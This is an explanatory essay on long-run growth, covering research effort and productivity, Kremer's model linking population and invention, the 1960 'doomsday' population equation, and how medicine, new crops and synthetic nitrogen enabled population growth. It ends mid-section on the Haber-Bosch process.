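# Long-run growth in population and research, and whether the number of researchers can keep doubling

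## How headcount and research productivity together produce growth

Long-run economic growth is the sustained rise in what an economy can produce per person. Growth theorists attribute it mainly to better technology, including crop varieties and vaccines as well as machines, and they attribute better technology to the people who look for it. For two centuries, the number of those people has risen very fast, which has roughly offset the fall in the percentage improvement that each of them adds.

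If each researcher's proportional contribution keeps falling, growth will last only while the number of researchers keeps rising. That number has risen so far because populations grew and a larger share of workers went into research. Neither trend can continue without limit, and AI systems that do research may or may not replace them. Whether the number of researchers can keep rising depends on how it, the difficulty of research and the growth of technology affect one another.

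Researcher headcount is the number of people doing research, usually counted in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one. Research effort, written S, is the total research labour that an economy applies. The technology level, written A, is how much an economy can produce from given inputs. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour, machinery and other inputs do not account for. Research productivity is A's percentage growth rate divided by S. It does not directly measure the productivity of farms or factories, which can rise while research productivity falls.

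Effort also differs from headcount because many studies calculate effort from research spending. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million a year on research when a scientist earns $20,000, and later spends $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 "effective" researchers both times. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500 scientists.

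### Why the total number of researchers matters

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them gets in the way of another's, but ideas are nonrival. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates the difference with computers and the software that runs on them. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but someone has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it at the same time.

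If a company builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines and the same number of workers, it doubles its output without having to invent the product again. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per worker and on the total stock of ideas, not ideas per worker. Twice as many researchers can find more ideas for everybody, including people who do no research.

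The relevant number of researchers is closer to the world's total than to any one country's. As Jones points out, nobody believes that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through the ideas of its own researchers.

### The growth identity and the idea production function

The simplest statement of the matter is an identity:

growth rate of A = research effort × research productivity

By definition, the growth rate of technology equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. If a million researchers produce 2% growth a year, and later two million produce 2%, research productivity has halved. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to test an assumption common in growth models, that research productivity stays constant. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a fixed percentage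 forever, and a permanent increase in their number would permanently raise the growth rate. The paper's measurements show research productivity falling steeply. As the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues, that decline alone does not mean stagnation, because research effort can rise to compensate.

To explain why research productivity changes, economists use an idea production function:

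growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant α (alpha) sets the scale. It absorbs the choice of units and whatever about research stays the same over time.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of progress rises when research effort rises at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. At λ = 0.75, it gives about 1.7 times the growth, and making progress ten times as fast would take about 21.5 times the effort. One reason λ can fall below 1 is duplication, as when two laboratories chase the same result. Another is that an expanding field may have to recruit less able people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of their study, note that measuring effort as spending divided by wages already corrects for some of this drop in ability, because less able researchers earn less. They also suspect that crowding does more harm in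 a sudden expansion than in a gradual one. They find no consensus on the value of λ, and it could exceed 1 if researchers help one another enough.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly proportional progress gets harder as technology advances. It is a net figure, because earlier discoveries give later researchers better instruments and methods but also use up the easier finds. If research effort stays constant, technology grows by a constant percentage each year when β = 0, and by a constant absolute amount, and so a shrinking percentage, when β = 1. When β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

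Much of the argument over whether ideas are "getting harder to find" depends on this difference between percentages and absolute amounts. In Clancy's example, steady research adds 1.5 bushels of corn an acre every year, so yields grow by 1.5% a year when they stand at 100 bushels and by 1% when they stand at 150. Some critics see no decline there, since the same work still brings the same number of bushels. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, so by their convention research productivity has fallen by a third. They use this convention because steady growth in living standards is also measured in percentages. They concede that a more accurate title for their study would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

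### Steady growth

Let research effort grow at a constant rate of n per cent a year, and look for a path on which technology also grows at a constant rate, g. On the right-hand side of the production function, the rise in S pushes growth up by λn per cent a year, and the rise in A pulls it down by βg per cent a year. Growth stays constant only when the push and the pull are equal:

λn = βg, and therefore g = λn/β

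Technological growth slows when it is above this rate, because research gets harder faster than research effort grows, and it speeds up when it is below this rate. Models with this property are called semi-endogenous growth models because people inside the model produce the technology, but steady long-run growth requires research effort to keep growing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on how AI might speed up research, put numbers to the formula. They take λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and growth in effort of 4% a year:

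g = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

Research productivity falls by 4% a year, the same rate at which research effort rises. One percentage point of that fall is due to crowding, and the other three are because further progress gets harder.

The value of 0.75 for λ is an assumption that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and colleagues. It has little effect on the steady growth rate. With λ = 1, the same evidence gives a β of 3.1, and the formula yields 1.29% a year instead of 1.25%. A lower λ attributes more of the fall in research productivity to crowding and less to the advance of technology, so β is lower too and the ratio of λ to β hardly changes.

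The formula does not include the share of workers in research. If a country (or better, the world) permanently doubled that share, growth would jump to about 1.7 times its old rate and then gradually return to it, leaving technology about 24% higher than it would otherwise have been. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) also finds, in a fuller model with physical capital, that research intensity changes the level of output and the path towards it, while population growth drives the long-run growth rate. But if old knowledge also becomes obsolete, and past discoveries make new ones hard enough to find, the economy may never settle down and can swing between bursts and lulls of innovation. The paper presents the numbers behind those swings as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates for a real economy.

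If research effort stops growing, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero, but technology keeps improving at a slowing rate. With the same λ and β and initial growth of 1.25% a year, growth halves in about 33 years and falls to roughly 0.3% after a century. Over that century, technology rises to about 1.8 times its starting level, compared with about 3.5 times if effort had kept growing at 4% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same equation to AI research, calls this pattern "fizzling out". With constant research effort, growth would speed up only if β were below zero.

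### From growth rates to doublings

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year gives the approximate doubling time in years, which is known as the rule of 70. Something that grows by 35% a year doubles in about two years. The rule also works for decline, so research productivity that falls by 4% a year halves in about 17.5 years. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the rule gives the following.

| Growth of research effort per year | Effort doubles in | Steady growth of technology per year | Technology doubles in |
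|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17.5 years | 1.25% | 56 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 0.63% | 112 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 0.31% | 224 years |

In every row, technology takes 3.2 times as long to double as research effort does, because β/λ = 3.2. Each doubling of technology therefore takes 3.2 doublings of effort, or about a ninefold increase. Each doubling of effort eventually raises technology by about 24%, so future growth depends on how many more times effort can double.

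### What papers, patents and productivity measure

All these calculations take A as known, and nobody observes it directly. Researchers use stand-ins, and the stand-ins can disagree.

Papers are easy to count, but they differ enormously in how much they contribute, so a scientist who publishes as many papers as a predecessor may be adding more to knowledge or less. Citations are a noisy record of how other scientists respond to a piece of work. Patent counts are closer to technology, since they cover inventions that someone thought worth protecting, but they give a trivial invention the same weight as a great one.

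Total factor productivity is the closest measure of what the growth equation describes. It also captures entirely new kinds of technology, which a count of transistors or bushels would miss. But it changes for reasons unrelated to research, too. Clancy mentions a shift in consumer spending towards services and a decline in people's willingness to move for work, both of which can slow measured productivity growth even when research is as productive as ever.

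Whether research productivity appears to be falling can depend on how it is measured. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. The link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth held fairly steady, while the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for declined. If patents are a fair count of ideas, then part of the measured fall in research productivity comes from outside research, and the β that economists estimate from total factor productivity overstates how much harder invention has become. But patents are so unequal that this assumption is doubtful. Total factor productivity remains the relevant measure for the growth of living standards, but it is a poor guide to how productive laboratories are.

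### Two meanings of "without productivity gains"

Could research keep expanding, and technology keep growing, without productivity gains? The answer depends on whose productivity is in question.

Technology can keep growing without a rise in output per researcher. In the worked example, each researcher's proportional contribution falls by 4% a year, but technology still grows by 1.25% a year because the number of researchers rises enough to offset the decline.

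Jones doubts that improving the quality of researchers could replace increasing their number. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, someone with twenty years of education is much more productive than someone with none, but the next generation, also with twenty years, is no more productive than the last. For quality to grow indefinitely, a child whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. Education has raised growth for long periods while it was spreading, but it is unlikely to do so forever.

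If the phrase means no rise in the wider economy's ability to feed, heal, educate and pay more researchers, the answer is very different. Research effort growing by 4% a year increases about fiftyfold in a century. If one person in a thousand does research and the population stays fixed, one in twenty would be a researcher after a century, and after two centuries there would have to be more than twice as many researchers as people. So the population has to grow too, which requires more food and fewer early deaths. People also have to be free to leave farming. If ten farmers can feed only eleven people, only one person in eleven is left for all other work, including building, soldiering and research.

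As an economy grows richer, scientists' wages rise along with everyone else's. In the framework of Bloom and colleagues, an economy that spends a constant share of its income on research can therefore hire researchers only in proportion to its population. Better technology also increases the number of researchers, because it helps more people survive and lets more of them spend their youth in school and their careers in research. The growth rate n, which the formula takes as given, thus depends in part on technology that earlier researchers produced.

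## How more people led to more inventions and then to more people

For most of history, better technology did not make people much richer. A new crop or a better plough let a region feed more people, and its population grew until the average person was about as poor as before. Economists call this a Malthusian economy, after the English economist Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. The larger population also contained more possible inventors, and because ideas are nonrival, everyone could use what they found.

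Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines the two effects in one model and tests it on population estimates going back a million years. The model offers an explanation for how the number of people who might find new ideas grew so much before anyone worked as a researcher, and helps explain why that growth later slowed.

### Kremer's model

Output in the model depends on technology, people and land:

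output = A · P^(1−τ) · T^τ

P is the population, T is the fixed amount of land, and τ (tau) is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate of that share. Because land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the one before. If τ is one-third, doubling the population while technology stays the same cuts income per person by about 21%.

Population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below. That level need not be bare physical survival, since incentives to have children can move it up or down. In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts immediately to the number of people that the technology can support at that income. Doubling A then allows the land to support eight times as many people, and a 1% improvement supports about 3% more. In general:

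growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / τ

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology therefore grows in proportion to the population:

growth rate of A = g · P

Here g stands for inventiveness per person. This is the idea production function with the whole population as research effort, λ = 1 and β = 0. Putting the two growth equations together gives:

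growth rate of P = (g/τ) · P

A world of 200 million people should therefore grow at twice the percentage rate of a world of 100 million. Bacteria with unlimited food grow exponentially, doubling in the same few hours however many there are. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, points to human ingenuity as the advantage that bacteria lack. In Kremer's equation, this ingenuity makes each doubling of the human population come faster than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date if nothing interrupts it.

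Setting β at 0 is a strong assumption, and Kremer also works through a more general equation that Charles Jones had proposed, in which the absolute increase in technology depends on A^φ. Kremer's φ (phi) equals 1 − β. Population growth is then proportional to

P^(λ − τβ)

Each improvement in technology allows a more than proportional increase in population, so growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, provided λ is larger than τβ. If every invention adds the same absolute amount to technology (β = 1) and λ = 1, the exponent is two-thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic.

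Whether population growth accelerates depends partly on land's share. With the modern values of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a land share of one-third gives an exponent of −0.05, so population would grow at a nearly constant percentage rate. If land's share is one-tenth, a figure Kremer uses in a version of the model with capital, the exponent is about 0.5 and growth would accelerate.

Kremer's own estimates, λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, make progress look much easier. He gets them by combining the historical pattern with modern growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population. But he uses the whole population as the input. Research effort has recently grown several times faster than population, so using it as the input instead gives a much steeper fall in research productivity.

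### A million years of population estimates

Kremer divided the period from one million BC to 1990 into 37 intervals and compared the world's population at the start of each with its growth rate over the interval. Most of his figures before 1900 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. If technology had advanced at a steady rate regardless of population, the growth rate would be unrelated to population, and a line fitted to the data would be flat and above zero.

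The fitted line rises by about 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth for each additional billion people, and its intercept is −0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The slope hardly changes when Kremer drops the data from before 200 BC, and it lies between about 0.5 and 0.8 when he uses three other scholars' population estimates.

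The table compares some of his population data with the growth that a slope of 0.524 implies.

| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth implied by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
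| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The line fits the growth estimates well between 1500 and 1900 but poorly in ancient times, when estimated growth was sometimes five or ten times what the line predicts. Those errors barely affect the regression because they are only about a tenth of a percentage point or less, so the high overall fit comes mostly from the last few centuries.

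Kremer has some answers to this. When he gives longer intervals more weight, the slope is nearly the same, though population then accounts for only 62% of the variation. Average growth rates over very long periods also rise. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. These averages show that growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution, but not that it was proportional to population.

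### Regions cut off by the sea

Populous countries are often not the most inventive or the richest, which is consistent with the model because countries can use one another's inventions. Poverty may also make people less inventive, which could explain why research output was low in China and India despite their size. Over long periods, this effect would not stop the feedback between population and invention, because income per person in a Malthusian economy stays about the same as population grows.

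A fairer comparison needs regions that could not learn from one another. The end of the last ice age created such regions around 10,000 BC, when melting ice caps raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

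| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced of the five |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
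| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | No surviving inhabitants |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Tasmanians had once made bone tools and lost the skill. The last people on Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

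Those odds do not rule out other causes related to land area. A larger landmass probably has more plant and animal species that people can domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate that advantage from the number of inventors. The model predicts exact quantities poorly. When Kremer sets it to reproduce the density of the Old World, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the estimate for 1500. It also needs a link between population and growth about six times as strong as the one in his worldwide regression. The comparison is better evidence that isolation and small numbers hold technology back than that progress is strictly proportional to population.

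### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, re-examined the population data and found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data sets that economists had not previously analysed did not clearly show the trend either, and the best-grounded ones were at least weakly in tension with it. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single jump from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth hyperbolic trend since farming began.

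The early acceleration in population growth depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. Kremer's table gives a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averaged 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% after it. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, which is 50% higher, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034% a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point about AD 1 in a reply to Garfinkel, and provisionally accepted that the data between 10,000 BC and 1500 are weak evidence about acceleration. But he was not persuaded that history consists of jumps. A model with three eras of steady growth, for hunting, farming and industry, has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The data after 1500 are the most reliable, and they show growth speeding up continuously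 instead of settling at a new constant rate. In Christiano's view, discarding the doubtful figures removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration but does not weaken the rest.

In a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) tested the smooth curve more formally. He fitted a model to the value of the world's total output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, growth tends to rise with output, but random shocks such as plagues and wars push it up or down, so two histories with the same underlying tendency can take off thousands of years apart. The model fits the whole record well.

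Roodman then fitted the model only to data up to a given date and compared its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the predictions, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surge. Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is closer to Garfinkel's view than the model's good overall fit would suggest.

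His test also relies on poor data. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of early output are largely estimates of population multiplied by a subsistence income. The starting figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each.

Garfinkel also doubts that invention drove as much of the growth before modern times as Kremer's model implies, and he notes that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. The exponent of −0.05 from the modern values of λ and β shows how this can happen. Growth was far faster in recent centuries than in prehistory, and larger populations had more potential inventors, but nobody has good enough data to show that a single equation related population size to growth for ten thousand years.

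### Rewards for invention

If the nineteenth century was a break from the past, something other than the number of people must have changed. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, working paper 1999, journal version 2001) suggests that inventors began to keep more of the value of their inventions.

Jones starts with the same loop between people and ideas, but assumes that only some people are inventors. People divide their time between working and raising children, and workers choose between producing goods and searching for ideas. A fraction of the economy's output goes to inventors, through patrons, prizes, patents or more general property rights. Workers move between the two kinds of work until wages are equal, so the fraction of output that pays for invention is also the fraction of the workforce that does it.

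In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Three factors multiply to give roughly that total:

- A larger population accounts for a factor of 108.
- Help from earlier discoveries accounts for a factor of 4.
- Better rewards for inventors account for a factor of 245.

Population contributes nearly seven doublings, earlier discoveries two, and rewards almost eight. Without the large improvement in rewards during the twentieth century, the simulated Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

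The factor of 245 comes from fitting a simulation to the historical record, not from measuring patent law or inventors' incomes. The population loop alone does not reproduce that record exactly, so Jones adds changes in rewards and temporary losses of productivity, such as wars and famines, to make the simulation match. The effects of anything else that moved people into invention or made them better at it, including the rise of organised science, could also be included in the factor. Still, the result is an important correction to Kremer's simplest model, because the number of people looking for ideas can grow much faster than the population, but only while their share of the workforce has room to rise.

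### The date of infinity

Kremer's line leads to an absurd conclusion if anyone extends it. When a population grows at a rate of c × P, the time left until it becomes infinite is 1/(c × P). The slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion makes c equal to 0.00524, and in 1960 there were 3.02 billion people:

1 / (0.00524 × 3.02) ≈ 63 years

That implies population would become infinite in about 2023. It would double each time the remaining period halved, reaching 6 billion after 32 years, 12 billion after 47 and 24 billion after 55.

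Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had reached nearly the same result three decades before Kremer. They were electrical engineers at the University of Illinois and had no economic model. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people who can communicate form something like a coalition against nature, so that larger numbers make each person better off and growth speeds up. They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

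population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and the paper's title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was von Foerster's birthday and the exact date was a joke. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way. Kremer's date of 2023 falls inside that margin, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both calculations use much the same population history.

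The day has now passed. World population is about 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, while the formula gives about 205 billion for the start of 2026. But the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also found that they held until the 1990s.

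The trend in growth rates had changed much earlier. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, examined 206 population figures and found that the doomsday curve describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, followed by six decades of the opposite pattern. The total population took longer to fall below the curve because growth in the 1950s and 1960s had been faster than the long-run relation implied. The formula gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, and the actual number was 5.3 billion. Slower growth brought the total below the curve only after that.

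The engineers may not have fully believed their own forecast. Javier Birchenall reviewed the paper's successes and failure in *Science* in 2026, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected that the review overlooked the paper's irony. Rocha, who had discussed the equation with von Foerster, reports that he wanted to show that past data can't be used to predict a society that adapts, and to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

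Replacing population with total output postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. Starting from the 2019 economy, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He does not take this literally. The time new technology takes to spread is enough to prevent an actual infinity, and when he adds natural resources that production uses up, the simulated boom turns into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that self-reinforcing growth is unstable and that the model omits something that becomes important at large scale.

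### Why ideas stopped turning into people

For population, that missing element was people's choice to have fewer children. Kremer's line predicts that a population of 8.3 billion will grow 4.3% a year, and von Foerster's formula predicts about 4.4%, enough to double the population in roughly 16 years. Growth actually peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had fallen by half by 2020, so both predictions are now more than four times the actual rate.

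Neither famine nor crowding caused the slowdown. Kremer's fuller model lets population adjust gradually and limits how fast it can grow. Income per person stays level only if the population growth rate equals the technological growth rate divided by land's share of output. If that share is one-third and population grows by at most 2.1% a year, the fastest rate the world has managed, income per person rises whenever technology grows faster than 0.7% a year. This holds even if extra income at first leads to more surviving children.

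Eventually higher income begins to reduce births. Kremer lists several reasons from earlier research. As wages rise, parents give up more income when they spend time on children, especially as women's earning power rises. Parents and children also stay in education longer, and support between generations changes.

In Jones's model, rising wages first increase births and later reduce them. Very poor parents must spend most of their earnings on staying alive, so higher wages let them afford more children. Once subsistence takes up only a small part of their income, a higher wage mainly increases how much they give up for each hour spent with a child, so they have fewer children. Meanwhile, better living standards reduce deaths.

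In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, and population grows quickly because birth rates stay high for a time. Then birth rates fall too. The record population growth of the 1960s came from the gap between the two rates, so it was partly a temporary effect of the transition and partly a continuation of Kremer's long acceleration.

This break was hard to see when Kremer wrote. His preferred statistical test showed little evidence of a change at 1970, but he argued that the slowdown was different in kind from earlier ones because it was caused by rising incomes rather than war, plague or tyranny. Three more decades of data have supported his argument.

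Von Foerster and colleagues imagined that governments would need a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level and bring the average family to slightly more than two children. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. Humanity is probably already having too few births to replace itself, according to an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). Some governments did restrict births, most forcefully in China, but fertility also fell in countries that never tried to limit it.

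After the loop broke, technology kept improving, but it mainly raised incomes. Under these conditions, Kremer's general model leads to the steady-growth formula g = λn/β, where n is the population growth rate. Faster technological progress raised n in the Malthusian world but tends to lower it at high incomes, so better technology no longer automatically leads to more potential researchers.

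## What medicine, farming and fossil fuels did for population

Around 1800, the world had between 0.9 and 1 billion people. It now has about 8.3 billion, slightly more than three doublings. The population reached 2 billion in about 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, so the first doubling took well over a century and the next two took less than fifty years each.

Population had never grown this fast. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, puts typical growth at about 0.1% a year in farming societies and about 1% after industrialisation. By the rule of 70, that cuts the doubling time from 700 years to 70. Early population estimates are poor, but this hardly matters for 1800, because two common estimates, 900 million and 985 million, differ by only about an eighth of a doubling.

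For the population to grow, more children had to survive and farms had to produce enough to feed them. Medicine and public health helped more children survive, new crops and fertiliser helped farms produce more food, and fossil fuels helped with both.

### Fewer deaths in childhood

Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and life expectancy at birth was about 30 years. Today fewer than four in a hundred die that young, and life expectancy is about 73. The old average was low mainly because so many small children died. People who reached adulthood often lived into their fifties or sixties. *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) puts the gain in life expectancy at more than 30 years in a century.

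Saving a child adds more to population growth than prolonging an old person's life, because the child may later have children. Suppose women have five children each and half of the children reach adulthood. Each couple then leaves 2.5 adults, and with 28 years between generations the population grows by 0.8% a year. If 95% reach adulthood, each couple leaves 4.75 adults and growth rises to 3.1% a year. The doubling time falls from almost 90 years to about 22, even though women still have five children each. An extra ten years of life after 60 raises the population once but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

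Several advances reduced these deaths, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Vaccination against smallpox is the clearest case. The disease killed roughly 400,000 Europeans a year in the late eighteenth century. In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, showed that infection with cowpox, a much milder disease, protected people from smallpox. Smallpox still killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, but vaccination had eradicated it by 1980.

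The effect of clean water is harder to measure, because cities were growing richer and making other improvements while they began filtering their water. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtration and chlorination accounted for nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later studied 25 cities and found that neither clean water nor sewage treatment reduced total mortality substantially.

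Antibacterial drugs came too late to explain most of the rise in life expectancy in rich countries. American life expectancy had already risen from about 47 in 1900 to about 60 by 1937, when sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for many bacterial infections, came into use. Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith estimated that these drugs cut deaths from pneumonia by 17–32% and maternal deaths by 24–36%, but added only 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. Poorer countries received vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides almost all at once after the Second World War. Their death rates fell as much in a few decades as Europe's had in a century, which led to the record population growth of the 1960s.

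### Nutrition or medicine

The late arrival of drugs is central to a long dispute about why mortality fell. Thomas McKeown, a British professor of social medicine, pointed out that most of the decline in English deaths from tuberculosis came before doctors had an effective drug for it. According to an essay on the history site Brewminate, his 1976 book *The Modern Rise of Population* examined the possible causes of population growth and concluded that the main one was social improvement, led by better nutrition.

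McKeown's argument by elimination is weak if drugs are the only product of medical science it considers. People also learned from medical science to boil milk, wash their hands, isolate the sick and keep sewage out of wells. Good food also didn't protect people as reliably as McKeown's theory requires. Until about 1750, English aristocrats lived no longer than labourers, despite eating far better.

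In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person in different decades. The whole curve rose over time, so a country with a given income in the 1960s had a longer life expectancy than a country with the same income had in the 1930s. If people lived longer only because they could afford more food and better housing, countries would have moved along one fixed curve as they grew richer. Preston attributed only 10–25% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to rising income.

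Cutler and colleagues use an updated version of Preston's graph to show that average health and income remain strongly correlated outside the rich countries. But after reviewing differences in health over time, between countries and within them, they tentatively conclude that better health ultimately comes from applying scientific and technical advances. In their account, income encourages some of those advances and education helps people use them, but income has only a small direct effect on health. They acknowledge that researchers have not reached a consensus.

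McKeown's argument for better nutrition is strongest for the nineteenth century, when doctors could cure very little. Preston's evidence favours medicine and public health in the mid-twentieth century, when the population grew by far more people. Even where McKeown was right, farms had to produce the extra food.

### New land, new crops and new varieties

In the nineteenth century, much of the extra food came from new land. Settlers ploughed up grassland in North America, Argentina, Australia and Russia, and railways and steamships carried the grain to cities. New crops also helped. The potato, which Andean farmers had domesticated thousands of years earlier, produces more food energy per acre than the grains it replaced. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian estimated that it accounted for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900.

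More cropland and higher yields both helped feed the growing population in the twentieth century. According to *Nitrogen and food production* (Smil 2002), farmers fed 1.6 billion people from about 850 million hectares in 1900, and 6 billion from about 1,500 million hectares a century later. Cropland grew by a factor of almost 1.8 (0.8 doublings), and higher output per hectare slightly more than doubled the number of people fed per hectare (1.1 doublings).

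Plant breeders contributed to the second figure. Traditional wheat and rice grow tall and top-heavy when heavily fertilised, and fall over. From the 1940s, breeders working in Mexico and funded by the Rockefeller Foundation developed wheat with short, stiff stems, and an institute in the Philippines did the same for rice in the 1960s. The spread of these varieties through Asia and Latin America became known as the Green Revolution.

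The Green Revolution's new crop varieties slowed population growth, the opposite of what a Malthusian model predicts. To separate the varieties' effect from other changes in the same countries, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, used the fact that breeders improved different crops at different times and that each crop suits only some countries' soil and climate. The varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010 and increased incomes. Gollin and colleagues estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world in 2010 would have been 17% lower and its population 223 million higher. In an earlier version of the study, they found that adopting the varieties reduced both deaths and births, so births must have fallen by more for population growth to slow.

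### Nitrogen from the air

The new varieties needed nitrogen, which every plant uses to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but plants cannot use it directly. For most of history farmers could add nitrogen to their fields only by spreading manure and other waste or by growing legumes, whose roots house bacteria that convert nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. According to Smil, even the most intensive use of these methods supplied at most 120–150 kg per hectare a year. In early twentieth-century China the average was about 50 kg, enough to feed about 5.5 people per hectare on a mostly vegetarian diet. China now applies nearly 200 kg of synthetic nitrogen per hectare and feeds more than ten people per hectare, who eat much more meat.

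The Haber-Bosch process removed that limit. It combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, over an iron catalyst, to make ammonia. Factories then turn most of the ammonia into fertiliser.

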